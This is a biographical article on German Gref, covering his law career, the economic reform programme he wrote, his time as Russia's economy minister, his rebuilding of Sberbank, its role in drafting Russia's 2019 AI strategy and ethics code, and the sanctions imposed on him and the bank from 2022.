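# German Gref: from law graduate and economy minister to head of Sberbank and champion of AI

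## Law studies, St Petersburg city hall and the economy ministry, 1964–2007

German Oskarovich Gref (born 8 February 1964) is a Russian banker and former economy minister who has run Sberbank, the country's largest bank, since November 2007. The Russian state owns a majority of the bank's shares, and the bank holds nearly half of the country's household deposits. Sberbank also develops artificial intelligence, including a chatbot called GigaChat, and Gref has become the best-known advocate of AI in Russian business.

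### Omsk, Leningrad and the City Property Committee

Gref comes from Panfilovo, in the Pavlodar region of what was then Soviet Kazakhstan. His family were ethnic Germans whom the Soviet authorities had exiled there in 1941. He entered MGIMO, the foreign ministry's institute in Moscow, and lost his place after the first year, according to one account, while according to another he failed the entrance exams for Omsk State University in Siberia. In 1981–82, aged seventeen or eighteen, he worked as a legal adviser to a district department in the Pavlodar region, then served two years in the Soviet army. He studied law at Omsk from 1985 to 1990.

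He then moved to Leningrad, soon to be renamed St Petersburg, for postgraduate study in the university's law faculty. His supervisor was Anatoly Sobchak, a law professor who was elected the city's mayor in June 1991. Gref finished the course in 1993 without defending a dissertation. He earned a candidate's degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, in 2011, four years after his term as economy minister ended. The career summary in ICC Moscow's *Herman Gref* lists the degree as one in economics.

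In 1991, while still a postgraduate, Gref became a legal adviser in the administration of Petrodvorets, the district around the Peterhof palaces. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Herman Gref* describes the post as rank-and-file. A year later he headed the district's agency of the City Property Committee, and from 1992 to 1994 he chaired the district property committee and served as deputy head of the Petrodvorets administration. In 1994 he moved to the City Property Committee's central office as deputy chairman, and later became first deputy chairman. In 1997 he became the committee's chairman, with the rank of vice-governor of the city.

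The City Property Committee managed the property St Petersburg had inherited from the Soviet state, including buildings, land and shares in local enterprises, and privatised much of it. A young lawyer there dealt with titles, leases and sale contracts under rules that were new in the 1990s. In August 1997 a sniper killed the committee's chairman, Mikhail Manevich, in his car on Nevsky Prospekt, and Gref succeeded him.

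Several of Russia's future leaders worked in city hall in those years. Vladimir Putin ran the committee for external relations from 1991, and Alexei Kudrin, later finance minister, ran the city's finances. Dmitry Medvedev, a future president, and Dmitry Kozak, later deputy head of the presidential administration, also worked there. *Liberal Insiders and Economic Reform in Russia* (Hanson and Teague, 2013) includes Gref among the people Putin worked with in the city. It is harder to say how close the two were. *The portrait of German Gref, Russia's most liberal kleptocrat* (Soldatskikh, Rubin and Badanin, 2023), a hostile investigation for the Russian outlet The Project, calls Gref a junior member of Putin's St Petersburg circle. The dates support that description. When Sobchak lost the mayoral election of June 1996, Putin and Kudrin lost their posts and left for Moscow, while Gref stayed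 and was promoted under Sobchak's successor.

He followed them in August 1998 as first deputy minister of state property, doing much the same work at the federal level. In 1999 he joined the boards of Gazprom, the state gas company, and Svyazinvest, the state telecommunications holding.

### The Gref programme

In late 1999 Putin, then prime minister, asked Gref to draw up an ambitious reform plan (The Moscow Times, 2012). Gref did the work at the Center for Strategic Research, a new Moscow think tank that he headed. As a property lawyer, he did not have to supply the economics himself. *Сравнительный анализ результатов реализации стратегических документов верхнего уровня* (Dmitriev and Krapil, 2021), which compares the results of Russia's main strategy papers, describes an unusually open process for its time, in which the centre brought in experts from many fields and held public discussions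 of the draft.

Gref presented the plan before it was finished. The Los Angeles Times' *Policymaker Says Putin Will Act Quickly to Reform Russian Economy* (2000) reports that four days after Putin's election in March 2000, Gref told a Moscow news conference to expect tax reform, a restructuring of the banks, private land ownership, and reform of the courts and the army. In *The Man on His Plan*, Bekker suggested to Gref that the draft resembled Ludwig Erhard's reforms in postwar Germany, with elements from Chile and South Korea. Gref rejected the comparison, especially with Germany, and said that no other country's model would fit.

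Götz (2001), in *Präsident Wladimir Putins Wirtschafts- und Gesellschaftsmodell*, classed Putin's economic position as ordoliberal. Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought in which a strong state sets and enforces the rules of the market but leaves firms and industries to develop on their own within them. Gref's circle of advisers had written the programme that Putin put forward along these lines. It relied more on economic growth than on social spending to raise living standards.

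On 18 May 2000 Gref became head of a new Ministry of Economic Development and Trade, with the job of carrying out his own plan. Accounts differ on what the government had agreed to. The Moscow Times reports that the 200-page plan became government policy in July 2000. According to Dmitriev and Krapil, the cabinet approved it in general terms but postponed formal adoption pending a revision that was never done. Project Syndicate's *Putin's Undercover Liberalism* says the government approved only an eighteen-month version. These accounts are compatible if the cabinet worked from short action plans and left the ten-year strategy as a declaration of intent. *Putin's Undercover Liberalism* and Dmitriev and Krapil agree that the measures to reform the state itself were gone. Dmitriev and Krapil add that the chapter containing them disappeared before the text reached the cabinet, though some of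 its proposals later returned in the action plans.

Tax reform came first and went furthest. Parliament passed it at the end of July 2000, in a process that Euromoney's *Reform rolls on with mixed success* describes as rushed. From 2001 a flat income tax of 13 per cent replaced a scale with a top rate of 30 per cent. The Moscow Times' *From Battered to Island of Stability* explains that the low rate was meant to make evasion less worthwhile. The tax on company profits was cut from 35 per cent to 24. Little of this was original to Gref, whose programme covered much of the same ground as one from 1996. The main difference was that Putin had a parliamentary majority, which Boris Yeltsin never had.

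Land reform, like banking reform, slipped into 2001, but the government did get a Land Code. It is less clear that deregulation succeeded. The Russian economy had been very free just after the Soviet collapse, but officials had since added what a speaker quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2001) called "unnecessary restrictions on business activities". By November 2000, Euromoney reported, the bureaucracy was doing all it could to prevent their removal. An economist writing in The Moscow Times' *20 Years of Vladimir Putin* (2019) nevertheless credits the programme with greatly lowering the barriers to opening and running a business. That is hard to reconcile with the figures in *Institutional constraints and economic development* (Gurvich, 2016). From 1999 onwards, the number of new firms entering the market each year was less than 1 per cent of the number of existing firms, against more than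 14 per cent in Brazil. Around 2005, Russia ranked 117th of 125 countries for the burden of regulation. The programme's missing chapter was the one about officials, and new laws on registration and licensing can coexist with such figures if the officials who apply them carry on as before.

Electricity was the only monopoly that changed visibly. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the state power company UES, separated power generation from the grid, brought private owners into the thermal power stations and wound the company up in mid-2008. Hanson and Teague credit the reform to Chubais, acting with Putin's tacit approval. The Carnegie speaker had warned in March 2001 that the interests behind Gazprom and the railways meant to restructure them in ways that preserved their monopolies. An article in *Russia in Global Affairs* later described Gazprom as the last natural monopoly still unchanged since its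 creation. Gref sat on Gazprom's board and repeatedly spoke out against monopoly in oil and gas, but this had no visible effect on the company.

### Thirty-six per cent

In 2010, at the end of the programme's ten-year term, the Center for Strategic Research and two economics institutes asked specialists to rate how fully the government had carried out each measure. The five-point scale ran from −2 (not at all) through 0 (about half) to 2 (completely). They then converted the ratings to percentages and averaged them, which gave 36 per cent for the programme as a whole.

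The 36 per cent figure is an average, so it does not show what share of the measures the government completed. A third of the plan could have been finished and the rest untouched, or nearly everything could have been started and then dropped. The Moscow Times (2016) mocked this sort of arithmetic by describing a planner who fits an air conditioner for the driver and records the plan as 35 per cent fulfilled. The assessment was also not independent. The centre that wrote the programme led the scoring, and Mikhail Dmitriev, who has published most on the results, was Gref's first deputy minister from 2000 to 2004. Reformers assessing their own programme might be expected to score it generously, which makes such a low figure easier to believe, but they might also have wanted to show that the government had abandoned a good plan.

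The spread between fields is more informative than the average. Dmitriev (2024), in *Implementation and Outcomes of Social Policy Reforms of Early 2000s in Russia*, gives these scores for the social chapter:

| Field | Carried out by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Pensions | 63% |
| Housing and utilities | 39% |
| Social assistance | 31% |
| Education | 24% |
| Health care and social insurance | 20% |
| Labour relations and employment | 10% |

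Unemployment had peaked at 13 per cent in the late 1990s, and the reformers' plan for the labour market was to make hiring and firing easier so that employers would take people on. The official trade unions, many members of parliament and officials in the social ministries resisted for years, and the amendments that finally passed contained only a small part of the original proposal. Unemployment still fell to 6 per cent by 2007, which Dmitriev attributes to jobs created by fast growth. The one measure he thinks did matter much for the labour market, lower taxes on wages, was in the tax chapter. By his account, carrying out a measure was only weakly related to reaching its goal across most of the social programme.

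Gref's record therefore has to be judged on the growth itself. Output rose by an average of 7.2 per cent a year in 2000–2007, which Gurvich treats as the period of the Gref programme, and by 0.9 per cent a year in 2008–2015, when the state took the leading role. He calculates that even without the effect of oil prices, growth was four and a half times as fast in the earlier period. But the two periods also differed in other ways. The later one included the world financial crisis and the first sanctions over Ukraine, while the earlier one began with idle factories, spare workers and a recovery that was under way before Putin took office. The economist in The Moscow Times, who admires the reforms, reports estimates that attribute a third to a half of the decade's growth to oil, which rose from $13 a barrel in 1998 to $97 ten years later. The tax reform probably helped, but these figures don't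 show how much.

Gref assessed the results himself at the 2010 conference, according to The Moscow Times' *Modicum of Success for Financial Strategy Over Past Decade*. If he could return to the early 2000s, he said, "I would start with the reform of power." In his view, the reforms that worked had political will behind them, a group of people with a stake in them, and a leader. He said the key failure was that he and his colleagues had neglected to reform the government and educate the elite who were supposed to carry out the changes. Many ministers, he said, had disagreed with what they had to do.

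### Oil money and the World Trade Organization

Russia created the Stabilization Fund in 2004 to save part of its oil income. When Russian crude sold above a set price, at first $20 a barrel and later $27, the extra revenue from the export duty and the extraction tax went into the fund and was not available for ordinary spending. The fund protected the budget against a fall in oil prices and kept some of the windfall from adding to inflation.

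Some biographical accounts credit Gref with the fund. Hanson and Teague more plausibly credit Kudrin, who as finance minister had overall charge of budget policy and whose ministry managed the money. Gref's role in defending the fund is clearer. Mikhail Fradkov, prime minister from 2004, wanted to cut value-added tax from 18 to 13 per cent and cover the gap from the fund. GlobalCapital's *Who controls Russia's economy?* records that Kudrin and Gref proposed keeping the rate at 18 per cent for three years, and that the government sided with them. In the 2008 crisis, the government used the reserves to fund a comparatively large rescue package without taking on much new debt.

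Gref's ministry was more clearly responsible for the talks on joining the World Trade Organization, and he was among the chief advocates of membership. He signed the bilateral terms with the European Union in May 2004 and with the United States in November 2006. Russia joined in August 2012, almost five years after he had left the government.

### A liberal minister and a growing state

Observers usually class Gref with the liberals of Putin's early governments, alongside Kudrin. Hanson and Teague name him among a group of presidential advisers who had all argued for minimal state intervention in the economy. Yet he kept his post throughout Putin's turn to statism, which Hanson and Teague date to 2003–05. During this period the authorities destroyed Yukos, then Russia's most profitable oil company, with claims for back taxes, and Gurvich describes a government extending its control over private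 companies in one industry after another.

The sources give different reasons for the loss of momentum. The article in Russia in Global Affairs blamed government fatigue and a shortage of practical proposals, since parliament would by then pass almost anything. The Moscow Times' 2016 account attributes it to the oil boom. Götz had warned in July 2001 that if growth disappointed, Russia might slide into authoritarian mobilisation or a bureaucratic imitation of reform. Growth was excellent, but reform slackened anyway. Dmitriev and Krapil, writing about a later strategy, describe how plenty of money can have this effect, by letting a government spend more on a problem that would otherwise force it to change an institution.

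Economic policy under Gref also had a state-led side. Gurvich contrasts the Gref programme with the long-term plan of 2008, which gave the state the leading role and relied on instruments such as special economic zones, an Investment Fund and the Russian Venture Company, a state backer of technology start-ups. The government had created all of these in 2005 and 2006, while Gref was minister. The zones and the venture company, together with Electronic Russia, a 2002 programme to computerise public administration, were also an early technology policy, but they did little to raise the national rate of innovation. The share of industrial organisations that had introduced technical innovations fell from 10.6 per cent in 2000 to 9.7 per cent in 2014.

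### September 2007

Gref lost his post as economy minister in September 2007, when Fradkov's cabinet resigned and Putin formed a new one. Official biographies, such as the World Economic Forum's *Herman Gref*, give only the year. According to Soldatskikh and colleagues, Gref was at the Krasnodar region's Moscow office with the region's governor, Alexander Tkachev, and the businessman Ahmed Bilalov when the presidential administration telephoned to summon him to Putin. When he returned an hour later, he was no longer a minister.

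The detail needs some caution because that investigation relies partly on the recollections of Bilalov, who was by then suing Gref in New York over the loss of his business. The two versions do not really conflict, since a cabinet's resignation ends every minister's term but leaves the president free to reappoint whom he likes. Kudrin kept the finance ministry. Gref's ministry went to Elvira Nabiullina, and none of these accounts explains why.

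Gref had sat on Sberbank's supervisory board since 2005, and in November 2007 an extraordinary shareholders' meeting elected him to run the bank. Putin sent Gref's predecessor, Andrei Kazmin, to reform the post office. Sberbank had grown out of the Soviet savings system and had a near-monopoly on household deposits. Its profits were rising by 20 to 40 per cent a year, but its infrastructure was outdated and it still treated customers as it had in Soviet times. By January 2023 it held almost 17 trillion rubles of Russians' savings, and 71 million people, half the population, used its app every month.

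## Rebuilding Sberbank and turning to AI, 2007–2021

### New managers and central software

Sberbank in November 2007 was old-fashioned but far from failing. Euromoney's *Sberbank’s biggest domestic rival is growing fast* says Kazmin's team had already turned "a sleepy state savings bank into a decent universal bank", one that serves companies as well as households. The government wanted a national champion with a strong position abroad, and Gref, who had never run a bank, was to build it.

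Gref started by hiring new managers, often from private finance. Anton Karamzin, formerly chief financial officer of Morgan Stanley in Russia, had not met Gref when a headhunter rang on 27 December 2007. Two days later he was preparing to sign a contract. The new managers adopted lean production, a method from the car industry for finding and removing wasted steps in routine work, such as serving a queue. Later they moved software developers into small, self-directed teams, an approach known as agile.

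Computing changed more slowly. In 2011 the bank set up SberTech, a software developer whose only client was Sberbank. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) reports that SberTech had 11,500 employees and more than 500 projects by 2020. In 2017 Sberbank opened the country's largest data centre at Skolkovo, the innovation park outside Moscow, though the biggest American centres are much larger. These projects were groundwork for artificial intelligence rather than AI itself, because a bank has to get its records into one place and one format before it can train a model on them.

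By the end of 2021 net profit had grown more than tenfold, by 1.2 trillion rubles, and by January 2023 household deposits had grown more than fivefold. Consumer prices rose nearly threefold over the same years, so in real terms deposits about doubled and profit grew perhaps fourfold. A tenfold rise over fourteen years is a little under 20 per cent a year, no faster than profits were growing under Kazmin. That pace is harder to sustain through two recessions and a pandemic than to reach in a boom, but Sberbank dominated household savings throughout. The improvement in service and technology is better evidence in Gref's favour. Soldatskikh and colleagues, who are hostile to him on almost everything else, found that everyone they interviewed acknowledged it. Sberbank still employed about 281,000 people in 2019, after the overhaul.

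### Purchases that disappointed

Gref was less successful at buying companies. In March 2011 Sberbank agreed to pay $1 billion for Troika Dialog, a Moscow investment bank. By 2016 he was calling it a "historical business" for Sberbank, according to The Moscow Times' *This Russian Doomsayer Doesn’t Believe in Banks, But He Runs One* (2017). In 2012 Sberbank bought Volksbank International, a Vienna-based group with subsidiaries across central and eastern Europe, for 505 million euros, down from the 585 to 645 million originally agreed. American and European sanctions undercut that expansion from 2014, and by the end of 2017 Gref was planning to shrink the physical network in Europe. Sanctions also hurt investment banking, which depends on foreign capital, so it is hard to say how much of Troika's decline Sberbank itself caused.

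The bank then expanded outside finance into what it calls its ecosystem, including food delivery, taxis, music, an online cinema and pharmacies. Soldatskikh and colleagues put the investment at over $2 billion. The non-financial businesses brought in less than 5 per cent of Sberbank's revenue and lost 54.1 billion rubles in 2021. That loss was under a twentieth of the group's profit that year, and a bank of this size can sustain such losses for a long time. Young delivery companies also often lose money while they grow. This defence doesn't extend to the luxury resort Sberbank built in Crimea, which has lost money since it opened.

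Sberbank's partnerships also went badly. In December 2017 it signed a binding deal to invest 30 billion rubles in an e-commerce venture with Yandex, Russia's leading search engine and largest technology company. Gref had sat on Yandex's board since 2014. The two companies ended their partnership in 2020, and he left the board that year. A joint venture with Mail.ru Group, the other big Russian internet company, broke down in spring 2021 over differences in management methods and corporate culture.

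### When did the interest in AI begin?

In July 2023 Gref said at a meeting with Putin that Sberbank had been investing "a lot" in AI for about 12 or 13 years, according to Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback*. That would put the start in 2010 or 2011.

Gref's date fits the founding of SberTech but little else. The earliest investment that Petrella and colleagues explicitly connect with AI is a venture fund of April 2016, which planned to back start-ups in financial technology, big data and artificial intelligence. The bank counted only ten "big data initiatives" in 2016, few for an institution supposedly five or six years into heavy spending, and then 575 within a few years. Gref's date is defensible if AI includes ordinary statistical scoring and the databases it relies on, but the evidence supports 2016 much better under the usual meaning of the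 term.

His public statements changed at about the same time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, in 2016 he presented digital business as a possible way for Russia to stop relying on oil and gas. He had already faced this problem as economy minister.

"I don't believe in banks," Gref told investors in London on 14 December 2017, adding that anyone who wanted to build one should not come to him or his team. Negative interest rates in parts of Europe were squeezing the margin between what banks pay for deposits and what they earn on loans, and Sberbank's managers feared the same would happen to them. They also expected technology companies to raise their share of banking services from 5 per cent to 13 per cent by 2021. They planned to turn Sberbank into a technology company, increase its income from fees and commissions by half by 2020, and expand its business outside banking, which they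 thought would also give some protection from sanctions.

Gref probably did fear that the bank's old business was dying, but telling shareholders so also helped him argue for keeping its cash. The Finance Ministry wanted Sberbank to pay out half its profit in dividends, while Gref wanted to wait until 2020 and spend on technology in the meantime. At the time, Sberbank was making record profits and was the most valuable company in Russia.

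Silicon Valley may have influenced these changes, though it is hard to show how much. Gref's managers wore jeans and branded polo shirts to the London meeting. Sberbank also ran a programme with 500 Startups, an American early-stage investor, that gave Russian founders three months in Moscow and one in Silicon Valley. The programme picked seven winners from more than 800 entries, including a company whose software reads X-rays and MRI scans. Soldatskikh and colleagues name Brett King, founder of the online bank Moven, as Gref's favourite futurologist, which suggests where Gref was hearing about the end of the traditional bank. The Russian company Yandex may also have been an influence. It launched Alice, a voice assistant, in 2017, while Gref was on its board, and Sberbank followed in September 2020 with a family of three assistants called Salyut, though Amazon and Apple had assistants before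 either company.

### A loan application

Banks use such models in lending, and the basic method is much the same everywhere. When someone applies for a consumer loan, the bank feeds in the applicant's income, job, existing debts and repayment record. If it also handles the applicant's salary account, it can add years of balances and payments. Sberbank's dominance in household deposits gives it a large advantage over its rivals in this kind of data.

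The model has processed many past loans, some repaid and some not, and identified the combinations of facts that tended to go with default. For the new applicant, it estimates the probability *p* that this borrower will stop paying.

That number is not yet a decision. Say the bank earns 8 rubles on every 100 it lends if the borrower repays, and loses 60 if the borrower defaults (both figures are only for illustration). Lending then pays on average when

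(1 − *p*) × 8 > *p* × 60,

that is, when *p* is below 8/68, or about 12 per cent. An applicant with an estimated risk of 5 per cent gets the loan. One at 20 per cent gets a refusal, or an offer at a higher rate. A better model leaves the formula alone. It improves the estimate of *p*, so that the bank turns away fewer people who would have repaid and accepts fewer who won't.

Software can apply the cut-off in seconds without anyone reviewing the file. People still decide what counts as a default, which data the model may use and where to set the cut-off, and they can reserve large or borderline cases for a credit officer. But a mistake in the model affects every similar application until someone notices it.

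Sberbank also used data for other purposes, such as spotting unusual transactions that might be fraud. Petrella and colleagues found that many small applications had reportedly made the bank much more efficient, though no single one had transformed it. Holding so much data also created risks. Soldatskikh and colleagues estimate that a leak by one employee in 2019 may have affected between 10 and 30 million customers.

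In November 2019, Gref said that Sberbank was no longer a retail bank but an "artificial intelligence company", according to *The Outsider* (Nocetti, 2020). This was plainly untrue of where the bank's money came from, but closer to the truth about how it had begun to work. A month earlier, Putin had signed a national AI strategy that Sberbank had drafted.

### The strategy of October 2019

On 27 February 2019, Putin ordered a national AI strategy, due by 15 June. *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (Bendett, 2019) traces the idea to the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body whose proposals Putin had approved in January. The record does not show that Gref persuaded him to commission the strategy. In May, according to *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019), Putin told Sberbank to write it by pulling together the ideas then in circulation. Yandex, Mail.ru and the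 oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed.

On 30 May Putin held a meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state and Sberbank had set up. He warned that anyone with a monopoly in AI would "rule the world" and demanded "technological sovereignty", meaning that Russia should not depend on others for the technology, according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) adds that he and his ministers raised the possibility of spending up to $1.4 billion over several years.

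Gref was more modest. Three days later he said on state television that he "wouldn't dare say anything about the top positions" but thought a place among the top five countries was realistic, according to TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019). Even that was ambitious, given that by 2020 Russia had 193 AI start-ups, compared with 1,226 in China and 8,161 in the United States.

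Sberbank's draft, which went to Putin that summer, proposed that at least half of Russian schools use AI to adapt lessons to each child, and that AI specialists earn incomes comparable to those in the ten leading countries. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences objected that it defined artificial intelligence incorrectly and was unclear about data exchange. Putin approved the final text by decree on 10 October 2019. The English version, CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), promises specialists "competitive financial remuneration" without setting a figure. It now defines AI as any set of technologies that simulates human cognitive functions and gets results on specific tasks "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work.

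The strategy promotes AI but also acknowledges its risks. It says that people may reject the results of neural networks because how they work is so hard to interpret. This is a problem, for example, for someone refused a loan by a model. The strategy also says that artificial general intelligence, a system able to solve varied problems as a person does, could have both good and bad social consequences. Its binding principles include the protection of human rights, including the right to work, and a ban on using AI to harm people intentionally.

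Petrella and colleagues offer several reasons why the Kremlin gave this work to a bank. Sberbank was the country's best-known example of a Soviet institution that technology had improved. It was also loyal, whereas Yandex had been in open conflict with the Kremlin. Some officials may also have wanted to keep AI away from the army and the security services, though this is conjecture. Other state companies offered little competition. Subsidiaries of Rostec, the defence conglomerate, bid to write the plans for 5G, blockchain and other technologies, but none bid for AI.

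### Who would pay

Alongside the strategy, Sberbank wrote a "roadmap" for AI, which the government also approved in October 2019, and a federal project to carry the strategy out. These two documents set out the funding. Nocetti writes that the decree raised the AI budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion, but the decree specifies no sum and only requires the government to provide funds in each annual budget. The larger figure probably comes from the roadmap, whose 392 billion rubles were worth about $6.1 billion at the time.

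| Roadmap funding to 2024, billion rubles | October 2019 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal budget | 57 | 91 |
| Other sources | 335 | 152 |
| Total | 392 | 244 |

The total shrank, but the state's share rose from about 15 per cent to 37 per cent. Sberbank offered 112 billion of the later total, including nearly 55 billion for AI in its own business. Petrella and colleagues conclude that the role let Gref appear as a good corporate citizen while making investments the bank would probably have made anyway.

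The federal project did worse. Its planned state funding had fallen from 90.5 billion rubles to 29.4 billion by the time the government approved the project in August 2020. A month later, with the pandemic straining the budget, officials proposed 16.5 billion for 2021–2023.

Gref's role in AI policy resembled his earlier move from writing the Gref programme to carrying it out as minister. In 2019 his bank wrote the plan, and the ministry he once ran took charge of the federal project. CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a notice from that ministry, lists him as co-chair of a government subcommittee on AI with the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov. Sberbank was the plan's author, an investor and a beneficiary, unlike the Center for Strategic Research, which had no business of its own that could gain from the Gref programme.

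Sberbank also stood to gain data. In August 2019, the bank and the city of Moscow were planning a platform for AI experiments on anonymised records of payments, fines and health screenings (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Gref, Moscow's mayor and two Kremlin representatives were to sit on its council. Nocetti repeats a suspicion that the Kremlin wanted to learn more about voters. The plan would have made that possible, but he gives no evidence that this happened.

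### AI Journey, the Alliance and the ethics code

Sberbank and several other companies launched AI Journey, a conference on artificial intelligence, in Moscow in November 2019. More than 5,000 people from 20 countries attended, according to Roscongress, an events foundation that helped organise it. In his speech, Putin thanked those who had drafted the strategy and told state companies that they bore the greatest responsibility for carrying it out. Sberbank presented Christofari, a supercomputer named after the first customer of the tsarist savings banks, which was then the most powerful in Russia and the twenty-ninth most powerful in the world. By 2021 the conference had more than 52,000 registered participants from 125 countries, according to CNA (2021), an American research organisation. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 one, because registering is easier than travelling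 to Moscow.

Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru, Gazprom Neft, the telephone company MTS and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund formed the AI Alliance at the first conference. Gref announced it and said that members would pool their knowledge and technologies. Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) gives a more practical purpose, to lobby for simpler rules on introducing AI and for a say in laws on driverless vehicles and on industrial and personal data. The Alliance's results came from this lobbying. Petrella and colleagues credit it with helping to bring about regulatory sandboxes, which from January 2021 let companies test new technologies under relaxed laws. They saw little cooperation among the members, which is less surprising given that Sberbank was about to fall out with two of them.

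The ethics code also goes back to that conference, where Putin suggested in his speech that companies and professionals draw up moral rules for dealings between humans and AI, as TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence* reports. The Alliance produced the text with the economy ministry, the government's Analytical Center and experts from HSE University in Moscow. Its members and other organisations signed it on 26 October 2021, with a deputy prime minister and the first deputy head of the presidential administration attending. Gref's part in the wording is unclear. Sberbank was one of many signatories, but its board also adopted a set of AI principles, which East-West Digital News' *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles* reproduces. Under these, Sber's AI is to be secure, explainable and controllable "as much as possible".

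The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) covers the design, construction and use of AI where Russian law and technical regulations do not already apply. It calls for non-discrimination, data security, respect for human free will and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. These rules are voluntary, and were written by companies that had lobbied for looser law. In August 2022, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog complained in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions* that much of the wording was too vague to follow. She cited the clause on human supervision of AI systems, which asks for it where "reasonably applicable". A bank that leaves loan refusals to software could read this as requiring a credit officer to review every refusal or none of them.

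## The war in Ukraine and sanctions, 2014–2026

### Before the invasion

Gref wanted more private capital in Sberbank, and at Davos in 2010 he proposed cutting the state's stake from 57.6 per cent to just over half. In September 2012 the state sold 7.6 per cent of the bank on the stock exchange for $5.2 billion. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union and the United States barred their investors from buying newly issued Sberbank shares or lending to the bank for more than 30 days, which made it hard for Sberbank to raise long-term money in the West. The sanctions did not freeze the bank's assets, block its ordinary dollar and euro payments, or apply to Gref personally.

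Gref's own name first appeared in January 2018, when the US Treasury published a list of 210 officials, politicians and businessmen it considered close to Putin. The Treasury said this "Kremlin list", which people often mistake for sanctions, was not a sanctions list and placed no automatic restrictions on anyone. Gref did not come under blocking sanctions, which freeze a person's assets and forbid dealings with them, until 2022.

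### The briefing of January 2022

About a month before the invasion, Gref, the central bank governor Elvira Nabiullina and other economic advisers gave Putin a report on what heavier sanctions would do to the Russian economy. In their account of the meeting, *How Putin's technocrats saved the economy to fight a war they opposed* (Financial Times, December 2022), Max Seddon and Polina Ivanova wrote that Gref warned of serious damage.

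Gref's aim in the briefing is less certain. He may have forecast heavy losses to argue against the war or to help the government prepare for it. If he thought open objection was useless or dangerous, he might have talked about economic costs instead. The account also appeared ten months into the war, when anyone who had been in the room had reason to want to be remembered as an opponent of it. The briefing does show that Putin had been warned of the economic risk and that Gref knew the war would hurt his bank.

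On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Gref was one of 37 businesspeople who met Putin to discuss the effects of Western sanctions. He stayed in his post and did not break publicly with the Kremlin. Many people had expected him to, according to Soldatskikh and colleagues, who report that he instead said the crisis only made life more interesting.

### Four sanctions lists

Canada listed Gref on the day of the invasion, and the other three followed within about six weeks.

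| Listed by | Date in 2022 | Legal ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 24 February | Special Economic Measures Act, for a "grave breach of international peace and security" by Russia | People in Canada and Canadians abroad may not deal with him or his property |
| United States | 24 March | Executive Order 14024, as a leader or official of the Russian government | Freezes his property under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with him |
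| United Kingdom | 24 March | Russia sanctions regulations of 2019, urgent procedure | Asset freeze and travel ban |
| European Union | 8 April | Regulation 269/2014, for supporting actions against Ukraine and as a leading businessperson | Asset freeze, ban on providing him with funds, and travel ban |

Neither the Canadian regulations nor the British sanctions entry gives a reason specific to Gref. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2022) gives the same general reason for everyone it added, their links to the occupation of Crimea and the violation of Ukraine's sovereignty. The British entry, reproduced in Government of Jersey's *Annex to Notice* (2022), relies on the Canadian listing, since the urgent procedure let a minister act on another country's decision.

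The U.S. Treasury (2022) was more definite, calling Gref a close associate of Putin and an adviser to him since the 1990s, and citing his years as minister and his control of Sberbank. The order's wording treats him as a member of the government, although he had left it in 2007. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/581* (2022) cited his "special invitation" to the meeting of 24 February as evidence that he supported or implemented actions against Ukraine. That is thin evidence, because a president who has just started a war will naturally summon the head of the largest bank, whatever the banker's views. The Council's other ground, that Gref leads a business in a sector that supplies the state with substantial revenue, is much easier to defend. None of the four documents accuses him of planning the invasion.

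The EU's sanctions entry for Gref wrongly places his birthplace, the Pavlodar region, in Kyrgyzstan instead of Kazakhstan. It mentions only Russian nationality, while the British entry lists him as both German and Russian.

In June 2026 the US Treasury removed Sergei Maltsev, a former deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, from its sanctions list, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported. Unlike Gref, Maltsev had left the bank. The EU's law database still marks the regulation that listed Gref as in force, though the Council can remove a single name by a separate act.

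### A bank without a foreign business

Western governments sanctioned Sberbank itself in stages. Canada banned all dealings with it on 24 February 2022. On the same day, the U.S. Treasury (2022) acted against Russia's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB, as part of a package covering nearly 80 per cent of the country's banking assets. American banks had to close the correspondent accounts that Sberbank held with them to make dollar payments, which cut it off from most such payments. Rappler reported in March that Washington had not frozen the bank's assets. Washington froze them on 6 April. The EU waited until July to do the same, partly because Europeans were still paying for Russian energy. The UK government also froze Sberbank's assets and banned it from clearing payments in sterling.

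Sberbank lost its European business within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sberbank Europe, the Vienna group built on the 2012 Volksbank purchase, had 187 branches, more than 3,800 employees and assets of 12.9 billion euros at the end of 2020. It had reported its best year in 2019, with a profit of 40.6 million euros. When the invasion began, depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Even a bank with sound loans can fail in such a run, because it cannot call in long-term loans in a day. At the end of February the European Central Bank declared the group failing or likely to fail, and on 1 March Austria's regulator barred the Vienna company from further business.

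Local banks bought the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries almost at once, and both reopened under their new owners. The Hungarian and Czech ones went into liquidation. Sberbank sold what remained of the Austrian company in June 2023, which ended its presence in the EU. Gref had already planned in 2017 to shrink this network, so he valued it less than he once had, but Sberbank lost it on far worse terms than a planned sale would have brought.

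Some of the disputes continue. In November 2026 Sberbank was seeking 1.2 billion rubles from the Italian bank UniCredit and its Russian subsidiary, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» хочет взыскать 1,2 млрд рублей с «Юникредитбанка» и UniCredit S.p.A* (2026). Sberbank says the two have withheld the money since 2022 to comply with sanctions.

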